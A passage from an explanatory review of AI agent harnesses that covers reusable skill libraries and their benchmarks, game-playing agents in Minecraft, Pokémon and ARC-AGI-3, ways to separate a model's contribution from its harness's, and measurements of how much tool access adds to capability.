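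Yuan and colleagues also gave the accumulated knowledge to new agents that ran on a weaker model. Seven of nine found diamonds, compared with three of nine that started without it. But maintaining the knowledge meant that OpenKAGE processed about 4.2 times as much text per game night as the version with no stored knowledge.

### Folders of instructions for office and coding work

In October 2025 Anthropic introduced Agent Skills, a format in which each skill is a folder. The folder must contain a file named `SKILL.md` and can also contain scripts and reference documents. A skill for the monthly invoice task might have this `SKILL.md`:

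```markdown
---
name: invoice-total
description: Totals a month's largest invoices and emails finance.
---
1. Run scripts/top_three.py for the month requested.
2. If the invoices use several currencies, follow
   references/currencies.md before adding them.
3. Show the manager the total. Send it only after approval.
```

The harness loads the folder in stages. At first the model receives only the name and description. If the task matches, the model reads the rest of `SKILL.md`. It opens the currency document only if an invoice requires it. The script can run without its code entering the context window.

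Loading a skill's full instructions only when they are needed saves tokens, much as tool search does. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu et al., 2026) found that the median `SKILL.md` has about 1,200 tokens, so loading 100 files of that length would take about 120,000. If each name and description takes 30 tokens, the model can instead start with 3,000 tokens and read about 1,200 more for the skill it chooses.

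The format doesn't depend on one company's model, and other harnesses have adopted it. SkillsBench tested it in Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, Google's Gemini CLI and the open-source OpenHands. SkillsBench also counted about 37,000 public skills in January 2026 and just over two million a few months later. Duplicates were removed within each source but not between sources, so the total may count many skills twice.

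Most of these skills are short documents rather than programs. Of the 767,430 folders the researchers could download, 59.9% held a single file. The average skill scored 6.2 out of 12 on their quality scale.

### Skills from people and skills from models

SkillsBench has 87 tasks, each in an isolated environment with a program that checks the result. Agents attempt each task with and without skills that people have chosen for it. The instructions never name a skill, so the agent has to find the skills itself. Across 18 combinations of model and harness, skills raised the average success rate from 33.9% to 50.5%, and every combination improved, by 4.1 to 25.7 percentage points.

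Skills helped most when they contained specialist knowledge. One task was to use US government data to find river stations at risk of flooding. Without skills, agents succeeded 1.9% of the time, because they used simple thresholds or the wrong statistical distribution. With a skill that named the distribution government hydrologists use and the functions to fit it, they succeeded 68.5% of the time. The average gain from skills was 28.8 points in natural science and 11.6 in software engineering, where models have had more relevant training.

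The 16.6-point average shows that good skills help a lot on tasks that need them. It doesn't predict how skills will affect ordinary work, because reviewers rejected tasks where skills made no measurable difference and chose skills from the top quarter for quality. Even then, agents did worse with skills on 13 of the 87 tasks. In some of these, the skill led the agent towards an elaborate method when a simple one would have worked.

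For three agents, Li, Liu and colleagues also tested skills that the model had written. One session read the task and wrote skills without solving it, and a fresh session then attempted the task with only those skills:

| Agent | No skills (%) | Skills from the model (%) | Skills chosen by people (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Opus 4.7 | 43.0 | 34.9 | 61.2 |
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 46.8 | 35.5 | 66.5 |
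| Gemini CLI with Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0 | 24.5 | 60.8 |

This is good evidence that skills a model writes in advance don't replace curated ones, but weaker evidence that they do harm. In an audit of Codex and Gemini runs, 10 of 12 never opened the new skills, so the content of the skills doesn't explain those failures. In some Claude runs, writing the skills took effort away from the task. In an earlier version of the benchmark, which Jiang and colleagues cite, the loss was only 1.3 points.

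The audit found some bad advice. One generated skill gave the units of a 3D scan as millimetres, and the agent submitted a mass that was wrong by a factor of a thousand. But the benchmark's maintainers later changed the checker to accept the millimetre interpretation too, so the task may have been ambiguous.

The tasks have changed as well. According to *Evolve Where It Matters* (2026), a paper on improving skills automatically, version 1.1 shares only 79 of its 87 tasks with an earlier set of 86, so scores from different papers can't be compared directly.

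### Saving what has already worked

The models in the SkillsBench test wrote skills before anyone had solved the task, whereas Voyager stores a program only after it has run and passed a check. *SkillCraft* (Chen, Gai and colleagues, 2026) tested an approach closer to Voyager's. Each of its 126 tasks repeats the same work on several items, such as analysing the history of five code repositories. The agent first works through the steps with ordinary tools and can then save them as a function with arguments. Four extra tools let it save, list, read and run skills. The harness rejects code with syntax errors and also checks the output, rejecting a skill if, for example, more than half the fields it returns are empty, zero or "Unknown".

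The token figures below are averages over the tasks that the model solved both ways:

| Model | Success without skills (%) | Success with skills (%) | Tokens without skills (millions) | Tokens with skills (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 87 | 90 | 1.23 | 0.26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94 | 96 | 1.36 | 0.40 |
| GLM-4.7 | 72 | 86 | 0.78 | 0.48 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 44 | 44 | 0.51 | 0.30 |
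| MiniMax-M2.1 | 93 | 94 | 0.42 | 0.38 |

Success never fell, and most models used far fewer tokens, but the library may not be the only cause. The agent with skills could also run code that called several tools, while the agent without them had to make separate calls and pass each result through its context. Such programs reduce token use even when they aren't saved, as in the invoice example, so a fairer comparison would let both agents write programs but only one save them.

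SkillCraft also gives some evidence that a skill's usefulness depends on which model wrote it. Four models each wrote a set of skills for eight hard tasks, and each model then used all four sets. With Claude's skills, every model solved all eight tasks and used 54% to 81% fewer tokens. With MiniMax's skills, the change ranged from 18% fewer tokens to 48% more. Eight tasks are too few to rank the models, but the result suggests that a strong model can write skills for a cheaper one to use.

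A model that writes new tools has a harder job, because it can't start from working calls. Xia, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Tool-Genesis*, gave models plain descriptions of what 86 MCP servers should do. A model had to design each server's tools and write the code. It did this either in one attempt or in a loop of up to ten steps in which it could run the code and fix errors. A fixed smaller model then tried to complete tasks with the new tools. The last two columns give its success relative to its success with the original tools:

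| Model | Servers that run, one attempt (%) | With repair (%) | Tools passing strict tests, one attempt (%) | With repair (%) | Task success, one attempt (%) | With repair (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 75.9 | 94.1 | 16.1 | 24.6 | 37.2 | 60.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 14.0 | 97.7 | 3.7 | 25.5 | 10.3 | 58.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 33.3 | 97.1 | 10.8 | 21.2 | 28.7 | 47.2 |

Repairing servers nearly eliminated startup failures but improved results much less on the strict tests, which include invalid and extreme inputs. An error message shows a model that its server has crashed, but not that a tool returns the wrong answer for an unusual date. This matters outside the benchmark because AI agents already help write many public MCP servers.

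### How libraries decay

A library can get worse even if every skill in it worked when the agent saved it. (Malicious skills are a separate problem.)

Duplicates accumulate because writing a new function is often easier than finding an old one. In Shi and colleagues' tests, Voyager's library grew quickly, while PSN's levelled off and later shrank as the harness merged functions. The researchers also had Claude Opus 4.5 tidy a finished Voyager library of 58 skills. It wrote 7 general functions, turned 20 skills into short wrappers and left 38 alone, so the library grew to 65. With the tidied library, the agent succeeded on about 69% of a set of later tasks, compared with 85% for PSN. Shi and colleagues conclude that it's better to reorganise during play, when the agent can test each change. Their conclusion is plausible, but PSN also differs from Voyager in planning and repair, so the comparison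 doesn't isolate the effect of timing.

Duplicate advice causes a similar problem. When OpenKAGE's agents shared every lesson as originally written, 14 of 30 made diamond tools, compared with 21 of 30 when they shared nothing. Yuan and colleagues suspect that repeated accounts of the same failure crowded out the rule that would have prevented it.

Retrieval also gets harder as a library grows. *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (2026) reran 84 SkillsBench tasks in increasingly realistic conditions. The researchers first told agents to load the right skills, then let them decide for themselves, then added distracting skills. Performance dropped substantially across these settings, even though the right skills were always available. In the hardest settings, agents had to search a collection of 34,000 skills.

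When Shi and colleagues retested skills that Voyager had already mastered, its success on them fell rapidly as it learned more. Poor retrieval may also explain this result, with the harness no longer finding the old functions. OpenKAGE instead shows its agents the 20 skills with the best records, along with any others that match the current goal. When Yuan and colleagues removed OpenKAGE's retrieval system, the number of agents that made diamond tools fell from 24 to 12. That system also supplies written lessons, so the drop doesn't measure the effect of skill retrieval alone.

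Skills can also fail when the software or data they depend on changes. If a company renames a field in its invoice system, a stored script that reads the field may crash or, worse, treat missing amounts as zero. The experiments described here provide little evidence of how often this happens, because SkillCraft uses services chosen for their stability, SkillsBench fixes the data and software for each task, and PSN was tested on one version of Minecraft. Live services are less reliable. Guo and colleagues found that fewer than half of ToolBench's API calls still worked. Rerunning each skill's tests after an update and retiring the skills that fail would be a sensible remedy, but it requires saving the tests with the skills.

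Errors can also spread from one skill to another. In one SkillCraft run, a function that looked up dog breeds returned no temperament for a rare breed. The function that called it crashed when it tried to split the missing text into words, and the function above that, which was compiling an encyclopedia, crashed too. When Chen, Gai and colleagues let skills call other skills, GPT-5.2's success rate fell from 90% to 79%, and its average token use rose from 0.26 million to 0.60 million. Claude Sonnet 4.5 still solved 96% of tasks, but its token use rose by more than half.

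One recommendation is to keep skill libraries small, with well-tested skills that don't call each other. PSN's results suggest that this is too strict, since its skills call each other constantly. This probably works because PSN can trace a failure to the skill that caused it. PSN also checks new code for calls to nonexistent functions before running it. In a test of 20 cases, this check and clearer documentation together reduced the rate of such bugs from 65% to 35%. A company whose harness can't repair skills this way is safer with a library of skills that don't call each other.

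### Will stronger models need a library?

If a model can write a correct program in seconds, there may be little reason to store one. A fresh program fits the current task and the current version of each tool, and nobody has to maintain it. Voyager's results give this argument some support, since the version without a library solved 11 of 12 new tasks. In SkillsBench, GPT-5.5 in OpenHands solved 51.5% of tasks without skills, a higher rate than eight of the weaker model and harness combinations reached with skills.

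The SkillsBench results, however, don't suggest that model strength is replacing skills. If it were, stronger models should gain less from skills, but across the benchmark's 18 combinations, the score without skills had almost no correlation with the gain from them (about −0.03). Claude Opus 4.8 gained only 8.4 points from a high starting score, while GPT-5.5 in Codex started slightly higher and gained 19.7. Chen, Gai and colleagues found that models with higher success rates tended to save more conversation turns by reusing skills, although MiniMax-M2.1, already at 93%, saved little.

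These tests don't include the newest models, and training may well supply general knowledge, such as the right statistical distribution for floods. But training can't teach even a very capable model rules that a company has never published, such as that the finance department wants totals in euros or that a manager must approve them first. The agent could ask each time or search old emails, but a three-line skill takes less work and lets the manager check the rule before the agent follows it.

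## Other game-playing agents, and what their harnesses contribute

Voyager plays Minecraft by writing programs that call ready-made functions such as `mineBlock`. In DEPS, GITM and JARVIS-1, by contrast, a language model plans and a separate controller carries out each step. VPT, DreamerV3 and SIMA 2 are neural networks that learned to turn screen images into game controls.

### Planners and pixel-based players in Minecraft

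*Describe, Explain, Plan and Select* (2023) introduced DEPS, in which a language model splits a goal into subgoals and a trained controller attempts them one at a time. When a subgoal fails, the harness describes the situation in words, and the model explains the failure and writes a new plan. Some subgoals can be done in either order, so DEPS considers how close the agent is to each. For example, a bed requires wool and planks, and an agent next to a sheep should start with the wool.

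*Ghost in the Minecraft* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) used handwritten scripts as the controller. Its agent, GITM, chooses actions such as exploring, mining and crafting, and keeps a text memory of what it has learned. JARVIS-1 adds images to its memory, so it can look up a past plan by what it saw as well as by the task.

OpenAI's VPT (Video PreTraining, 2022) learned to play Minecraft from videos of people playing. Contractors recorded about 2,000 hours of play along with their key presses and mouse movements. OpenAI trained one network on these recordings to infer the controls from video alone, then used it to label about 70,000 hours of Minecraft videos from the internet. A second network learned to imitate the labelled play and then improved through reinforcement learning.

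DreamerV3 (2023) learns without human examples. It trains a world model, a network that predicts what will follow each action, and practises on the predicted sequences. Google DeepMind's SIMA 2 (Bolton, Lerchner and colleagues, *SIMA 2*, 2025) plays many 3D games and follows instructions in ordinary language.

| Agent | What it has to work with | What it learns | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voyager | Game state as text, functions for mining and crafting | Stored programs | 63 distinct items per run |
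| DEPS | Text descriptions, a trained controller | Nothing lasting during play | More than 70 tasks, including a diamond |
| GITM | Game state as text, scripted actions | A text memory | A diamond in 67.5% of attempts |
| JARVIS-1 | Images and text, a trained controller | A memory of plans and images | More than 200 tasks |
| VPT | Pixels, keyboard and mouse | Network weights, from video and then rewards | A diamond pickaxe in 2.5% of ten-minute games |
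| DreamerV3 | Pixels and inventory, simplified controls | Network weights, from its own play | First to get diamonds without human examples |
| SIMA 2 | Pixels, keyboard and mouse | Network weights, across several games | Follows instructions in many 3D games |

(The JARVIS-1 figure comes from *Graph-based Agent Memory* (2026), a survey.)

GITM's 67.5% success rate and VPT's 2.5% are not directly comparable. VPT had to make a diamond pickaxe, which takes three diamonds, and had to aim at and dig out every block itself. GITM needed only one diamond, and its scripts did the digging. The training data for GITM's language model also included text about Minecraft's recipes, whereas DreamerV3 had to discover them, although it got a reward for each of twelve milestones. SIMA 2's tests measure whether it follows instructions, not how far it gets through the technology tree.

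A fair ranking would require every agent to have the same controls, starting position, time limit and number of attempts. The controls alone can change a result greatly, as they did when Yuan and colleagues ran Voyager without its ready-made functions.

### Pokémon with more and less help

The early Pokémon games need little skill with the controls, since the player has only eight buttons and battles wait for each decision. But they take a person about 25 hours and contain mazes and puzzles that require the player to remember what they have tried. David Hershey of Anthropic started the livestream Claude Plays Pokémon in February 2025. Independent developers then made versions for Gemini and GPT models. These versions later received some support from the companies behind those models, according to Mint's *How playing Pokémon became the ultimate test of AI's intelligence*.

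| Run | What the harness supplied | How far it got |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Red, 2025 | Screenshots, data from the game's memory, a navigation tool, notes, a critic | Near the third of eight gyms after about 35,000 actions |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, Blue, 2025 | Screenshots with a grid, data from the game's memory, a text map, helpers for routes and puzzles, a critic | Finished |
| Gemini, Blue, early 2026 | No map or ready-made helpers, but the model could write Python to find paths | Finished |
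| Claude Opus 4.7, Red, May 2026 | Screenshots with walkable tiles marked, notes, a zoom tool, saved screenshots | Finished |
| Claude Fable 5, FireRed, 2026 | Only screenshots from the game, according to Anthropic | Finished |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, FireRed, 2026 | Only screenshots from the game, according to OpenAI | Finished |

GPT-5 also finished Red in 2025, in 6,470 steps. Step counts are hard to compare across harnesses, because one step can be a single button press in one and a long sequence of presses in another.

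Joel Zhang's *Gemini Plays Pokemon* (2025) describes the harness he developed to help Gemini with many separate weaknesses. The harness read the player's position and team from the game's memory, and built a text map that filled in as Gemini explored. Gemini could call separate copies of itself to plan routes through mazes and solve boulder puzzles, and another copy criticised its play every 25 turns. Zhang considered the map fair because people build one in their heads, but he asked viewers not to treat the stream as a benchmark.

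Gemini 2.5 Pro took 813 hours to finish Pokémon while Zhang was still changing the harness, and 406.5 hours in a second run with an unchanging harness, according to Google's technical report, *Gemini 2.5* (2025). The second run also used a newer version of the model, so the halved time can't be attributed to the harness alone. Zhang also intervened occasionally in the first run. *Is Gemini now better than Claude at Pokémon?* describes him telling Gemini to stay on one floor of a maze, but Gemini left that floor anyway. The same article reports that models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all struggled without a refined harness.

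Newer models needed fewer of these helpers. *A year late, Claude finally beats Pokemon*, an account of the Claude stream, describes what stopped earlier versions. Claude Opus 4.5 spent about 50,000 steps in one office building because it ignored a key card on the floor, and another 112,000 in a mansion where it couldn't keep track of which switch opened which barrier. Opus 4.6 reached the last cave, Victory Road, in only about 30,000 steps, but then got stuck there for months. The player has to push boulders onto floor switches in the cave, and the model mistook the switches for decoration or items.

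Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5 finished FireRed, a remake of Red, without maps, navigation aids or data from the game's memory, but it published no step count, cost or code. For *I replicated the vision-only Pokémon run Anthropic showcased*, qingze therefore built a similar harness in about 800 lines of Python. Each turn, Fable 5 received one screenshot and its own notes, and could only press buttons or rewrite the notes. It won the first badge after 1,785 turns and $65.40, and the run ended at 2,000 turns. This is good independent evidence that the model can play from screenshots, but the run was too short to show whether it can finish the game.

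By late 2026, models from all three companies had finished a Pokémon game, two of them reportedly from screenshots alone. Finishing a game no longer distinguishes the leading models, though the time and cost of finishing still might.

The most recent run shows how much the controls matter. In *Developer says AI decision model Jev beat Pokémon Red*, Downing (2026) reports that Jev, which is a decision model and not a language model, finished the game in under a week in September 2026. Jev picked from lists of options, and Claude Opus 5 coached it when it got stuck. In another developer's version, Jev pressed the buttons directly and never left the first town.

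A model can still draw on what it learned about the game in training after helpers are removed. qingze instructed Fable 5 not to rely on remembered knowledge of Pokémon, but 141 turns before it received a parcel to deliver, the model had already noted which city to visit, whom to talk to and what to collect. According to *A year late, Claude finally beats Pokemon*, the first Gemini run got much further than an early Claude model because Gemini recalled that the way out of one city was past a tree the player can cut down. A win in such a well-known game may therefore reflect walkthroughs in the training data as well as the model's ability to explore.

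### ARC-AGI-3 and its two scores

ARC-AGI-3 largely avoids this problem because its games are new. The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that publishes AI benchmarks, released it in March 2026. Each game is a set of turn-based puzzles on a 2D grid. The player gets no instructions and has to discover the goal, the rules and the effect of each control by trying things, but people can solve every game.

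The score measures efficiency as well as completion. For each level, ARC Prize compares the number of actions the model took with the median for people who completed the level. A score of 100% is therefore well above ordinary human performance. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would score 48% on the public games.

Models scored very poorly on ARC-AGI-3 at first. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Claude Opus 4.7, although Opus 4.7 had finished Pokémon Red. By the end of July, GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 7.8% and Claude Opus 5 30.2%.

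OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributed part of Sol's low score to the harness. Sol produces private reasoning before each action, and ARC Prize's harness discarded that reasoning after the action. The model could still see its past moves and brief notes, but not the plans behind them. Once the history exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest part.

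Suppose a model works out on move 12 that a red block opens the door only when a blue block is next to it. If its note contains only "moved red block", the model has to rediscover the rule on move 13. Writing the rule in the note avoids this, but the model first has to identify the rule as worth recording.

OpenAI changed two settings. It kept the model's private reasoning between actions, and it replaced deletion with compaction, in which the model summarises a long history and continues from the summary. On the public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about one-sixth as much text.

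When GPT-6 Astra came out on 3 September 2026, ARC Prize tested it both ways on a set of games that it does not publish. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes that the model chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI's retained reasoning and compaction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model reasons before it acts. Four of them are:

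| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Approximate cost, Standard harness | Approximate cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

The bottom row is surprising because the Provider Adapter raised the model's score by more than 60 points with reasoning effort set to none, when the model should have little private reasoning to retain. This suggests that how the harness handles a long conversation matters a great deal on its own, although ARC Prize did not test the two settings separately.

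ARC Prize now reports both scores, which it treats as measuring different things. The Standard harness compares models from different companies under the same minimal conditions, and ARC Prize thinks a future artificial general intelligence (AGI) should be able to solve the games under those conditions. The Provider Adapter measures how well a model does with the features its developer designed for it. ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is an AGI, because the games have fixed rules and clear goals, unlike most of the world.

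OpenAI announced that Astra "saturates" ARC-AGI-3, and described the settings in a footnote as closer to real-world use. That is a reasonable argument for customers, since OpenAI's products retain reasoning and its models are trained that way. But its table compares Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 30.2% for Claude Opus 5, both measured with the Standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticises this comparison and acknowledges that TNW's own launch coverage had repeated it. The like-for-like figure for Astra is 62.7%, still eight times Sol's score.

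In *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3*, Strands Agents claims that score for Claude Opus 5 running in the Strands Agents harness. If both results came from the same games, the harness would account for a rise of nearly 70 points. However, developers can tune a harness on the public games, so the claim needs an independent test on hidden ones.

### Separating the model from the harness

A score belongs to a model and a harness together. Let *S*(*m*, *h*) be the score of model *m* in harness *h*. The effect of replacing model A with model B is

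*S*(B, *h*) − *S*(A, *h*)

and the effect of replacing harness *h* with harness *k* is

*S*(A, *k*) − *S*(A, *h*)

Each formula changes one thing and keeps the other fixed. If a comparison changes both, nobody can tell from the two scores how much each contributed.

Claude's win in Pokémon Red followed changes to both the model and the harness. Opus 4.6 got stuck in Victory Road and Opus 4.7 got through, but Hershey had added tools for zooming in and for saving screenshots. The new harness also let the model press more buttons in one step, but recent versions of the harness had lost a critic, some visual hints and some general advice. There is no published run of Opus 4.6 in the new harness.

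Opus 4.7 recognised the floor switches without zooming in, which suggests that the model itself contributed to the result. Step counts aren't comparable with those of earlier runs, because each step could now contain more button presses. Luck also played a part. Earlier versions had used the move Dig to escape from caves when they got confused, which reset the puzzles inside, but Opus 4.7 had thrown away an item that teaches it.

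In *Gemini 3 Pro vs 2.5 Pro in Pokemon Crystal*, Zhang describes a cleaner comparison, his race between the two models in the same harness, Gemini Plays Pokémon. Gemini 3 Pro won all 16 badges and beat the hidden final boss, while Gemini 2.5 Pro won four badges, according to Quantum Zeitgeist's *Google AI Agent Achieves Pokémon Victory with “Operation Zombie Phoenix”*. Differences between harnesses can't explain this gap, though chance could explain some of it because each model had only one run. The race also doesn't show how large the gap would be in a harness that gave the models less help.

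For ARC-AGI-3, three of the four scores needed for a full comparison are available on the unpublished games:

| Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | Not published |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |

The gap between 7.8% and 99.9% is 92.1 points, and how it divides between model and harness depends on which changes first. If the model changes first, it adds 54.9 points and the new harness adds 37.2. To estimate the split if the harness changes first, we can use the public games, where OpenAI's settings added 25 points to Sol's score. If they added the same amount here, Sol would score 32.8% with the Provider Adapter, so the harness would account for 25 points and the model for 67.1.

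Both calculations would be correct, but they differ because a harness's value depends on the model using it. The harness therefore doesn't account for any one fixed percentage of Astra's score. The missing score would at least show how far apart the two calculations are.

### When the model builds its own harness

One objection to this approach is that it treats the harness as separate from the model, although a capable model can build much of a harness itself. People get credit for taking good notes or writing a program to solve a maze, and it seems arbitrary to deny a model the same credit.

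Astra did something similar in another ARC-AGI-3 test, with a harness called PRO-LONG that let it run code. In a maze game with guards, it wrote a program to find routes, then added programs to handle combat, track moving patrols, and check its predictions against the game. ARC Prize notes that its human testers had no such tools, so it attributes the results to the model and tools combined.

*Continual Harness* (Karten, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested the idea in Pokémon. Zhang had refined Gemini's earlier harness by hand over many runs. Continual Harness instead lets the model save memories, write skills, create helper agents and revise its own prompt while it plays. In a later post of the same name, Karten reports that the system started without hand-made tools and reached early to middle milestones in Red and Emerald. According to *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026), it closed most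 of the gap to an expert-built harness, but Gemini Flash-Lite, a small model, stalled below 20%. This suggests that harness-building depends on the model's ability, because otherwise a weak model should have benefited about as much as a strong one.

In *Compiled Agency*, Huang and Xiao (2026) gave coding agents a description of a game, a way to interact with it and an empty file, and asked them to write a program that plays the game. The agents wrote StarCraft II programs that beat every built-in opponent that doesn't cheat, and the newest agents' programs also beat the strongest one that does. Huang and Xiao count the experiments an agent designs as part of its capability. They replayed more than 5,000 saved versions of the programs and found that the agents investigated details carefully but seldom tested the version they submitted.

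Letting a model write a program doesn't always help this much. *Think Offline, Act in Real Time* (2026) tested Qwen3.8-27B both controlling games directly and writing code to control them. On 31 tasks, its best average progress was 26.5% with direct control and 32.3% with code, and the code did better on 20 of the tasks. Some of the gain may come from extra attempts, because the code-writing agent could run and revise its program up to eight times, for a minute each, while direct control got a single three-minute game.

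The objection is convincing where the model built that part of the harness itself. It doesn't apply to Gemini's 2025 boulder-puzzle helper, which Zhang added, or to the Provider Adapter, which uses features that OpenAI's engineers designed. Likewise, choosing a harness is part of a model's ability only if the model makes the choice. A benchmark could measure this ability directly by giving every model the same basic tools, building time and number of practice games, and then using unseen games to score what each model built.

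## How much capability tool access adds

A change of harness raised GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 from 62.7% to 99.9%. Tools can also change what a model achieves outside games, which matters when developers and governments test a model for dangerous abilities before its release. The argument for giving the model tools in such tests has three steps:

1. Tools raise what a model can achieve, even if its weights stay the same.
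2. After the release, users will attach tools to the model.
3. A test without tools can therefore understate what the released model can do.

The first step is true of many tasks but not all, and the size of the gain depends on what the tool supplies.

### What tools supply

One thing they supply is exact computation. Lin and Xu (2025), in *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning*, print a problem about polygons inside a circle, with *m* sides of one length and *n* sides of another. The radius of the circle is the sum of the two lengths. The question is how many of the 10,000 pairs of *m* and *n* up to 100 allow such a polygon. The model reduced the geometry to one equation,

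*m* · arcsin(*x*/2) + *n* · arcsin((1 − *x*)/2) = π

and wrote a short Python program that checked every pair for a solution. The program returned 940. A model without tools could derive the same equation, but it would then have to do thousands of numerical checks in text.

Tools also supply current or private information. Claude Opus 5's training data ends in May 2026, according to its *System Card* (Anthropic, 2026). The model therefore can't have learned in training that a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) that July required 29 points out of 42, but it could find this with a search.

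A third benefit is that a model can check its work by running it. Lean 4 is a programming language for writing mathematical proofs that a computer can verify. *Autoformalizer with Tool Feedback* (2025) describes a system in which a model submits a proof to Lean, reads the feedback and revises the proof. Lean can confirm that the proof is valid, but not that the formal statement means the same as the original English problem.

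Files and databases give a model memory beyond its context window. ProgramBench asks an agent to rebuild a program from its documentation and a compiled copy. Opus 5 passed 83% of the hidden tests after one session. It continued from its saved code in four more sessions, each with a fresh context of up to a million tokens, and reached 93%. Some of the gain comes from the extra working time, but without the saved code each session would have had to start from scratch.

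Finally, some tools have effects in the world. In 2023, Boiko and colleagues connected GPT-4 to laboratory equipment, including a liquid-handling robot, and the system synthesised several substances.

### The same model with and without tools

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) has 2,500 questions in dozens of subjects, written to be hard for specialists and hard to answer with a quick search. Several developers report scores on it both ways:

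| Model | Without tools (%) | With tools (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 49.8 | 57.9 | 8.1 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 56.3 | 64.7 | 8.4 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 56.5 | 63.9 | 7.4 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 56.8 | 64.7 | 7.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813 | 42.7 | 60.0 | 17.3 |

With tools, Opus 5 could search the web, open pages, run code and call tools from programs. Anthropic limited it to a million tokens per question both with and without tools, so the gain doesn't come from a larger limit. This is good evidence that tool access adds capability, although it doesn't show how much each tool contributed.

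The last two rows are less certain. *Humanity's Last Exam*, a web page that reproduces Anthropic's results for Mythos Preview, gives a limit of three million tokens for the run with tools but doesn't state one for the run without them. The DeepSeek figures come from LLM Reference's *HLE With Tools*, which took them from the developer's documentation and notes that the documentation doesn't specify the tools. OpenAI reported 57.2% with tools for GPT-6 Astra but no score without them, so that announcement doesn't show how much Astra gained from tools.

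In mathematics, tools now add very little on some tests. Anthropic gave Opus 5 the 49 problems in the June 2026 edition of ArxivMath, which draws its questions from new research papers, and ran each problem four times. Opus 5 scored 90.8% without tools and 91.3% with them, a difference of one correct answer out of 196 attempts. It also got full marks on the 2026 IMO without tools.

Browsing tasks are at the other extreme, because a model without a browser can't attempt them as intended. BrowseComp tests whether a model can find facts that are hard to locate on the open web. Opus 5 scored 90.8% with search, page access and code, and Anthropic gives no score without tools. In Anthropic's tests of a pre-release configuration, a team of ten copies scored 93.6%, 3.1 points more than the best single agent, and finished almost six times as fast as a single agent with a limit of ten million tokens.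 Even a test with tools can therefore understate a model's capability if users later find a better way to organise the work.

### Compute-equivalent gain

Eight points on HLE and eight points on a coding test may represent very different amounts of progress. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain (CEG). It is the factor by which a developer would have to increase the computation used in training to get the same improvement without the tool:

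CEG = *C*′ / *C*

Here *C* is the training compute of the model with the tool, and *C*′ is the compute a model without the tool would need to match its performance.

Their example is Toolformer, the 2023 model that learned to insert tool calls into text. Its base model took about 1.5 × 10²² operations to train. GPT-3 took about 3.1 × 10²³, and Toolformer beat it on arithmetic. A model without tools would therefore need more compute than GPT-3 to match Toolformer, so

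CEG > (3.1 × 10²³) / (1.5 × 10²²) ≈ 20

Teaching Toolformer to use its tools took only about 0.1% of the original training compute. These are the paper's estimates for tools, all from models that are now several generations old:

| System | Tool | CEG | Extra training, as a share of the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toolformer | Calculator, search and others | From 1 (translation) to over 20 (arithmetic, some factual questions, dates) | About 0.1% |
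| WebGPT | Text browser | About 13 on long-form questions | About 0.01% |
| RETRO | Retrieval of similar passages | From almost no gain to 43, depending on the text | Under 3.3% |

Davidson and colleagues calculated these figures from published results and ran no experiments of their own. They have low confidence in each estimate but more in the overall picture. The Toolformer figure compares models from different families, so part of the gap may come from differences in training data or design. Researchers may also have chosen benchmarks that suited their tools.

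A high CEG can also mean that extra training compute does little for the task. If each tenfold increase in compute raises a score by *g* points, an improvement of Δ points has a CEG of 10^(Δ/*g*). Davidson and colleagues applied this formula to LATS, an agent that searches through possible sequences of actions. LATS scored 39 points more than ReAct on HotpotQA. They estimated *g* at 15 points from only two models, which gives a CEG of 10^(39/15), or about 400. If *g* were 5 points, the same improvement would have a CEG of about 63 million, although the agent would be no better.

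When no model can do a task without the tool, as with synthesising a chemical, *C*′ doesn't exist and CEG is undefined. CEG is therefore useful for calculators and search engines on tests that a model without tools can also take, but not for many of the actions that most worry safety researchers.

### The theoretical argument

Lin and Xu tried to prove that tools enlarge what a model can do, rather than only making it faster or more accurate. They start from a claim by Wu and colleagues that reinforcement learning on text alone changes how likely a model is to produce each line of reasoning, but can't add one to which the original model gave zero probability.

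In practice a probability of one in a trillion is as useless as zero. Lin and Xu therefore count only the trajectories *y* that a model produces for a problem *x* with at least some small probability *ε*. They call this set the empirical support:

supp_ε(*p*) = { *y* : *p*(*y* | *x*) ≥ *ε* }

Now take a problem that requires the output of a function with no pattern at all, so that the only way to learn the output is to run the function. If the output has *k* binary digits, a model with the function as a tool can simply call it. The same model without the tool has to guess, so its probability of producing the correct trajectory *y*\* is much lower:

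*p*_text(*y*\* | *x*) = *p*_tool(*y*\* | *x*) · 2^−*k*

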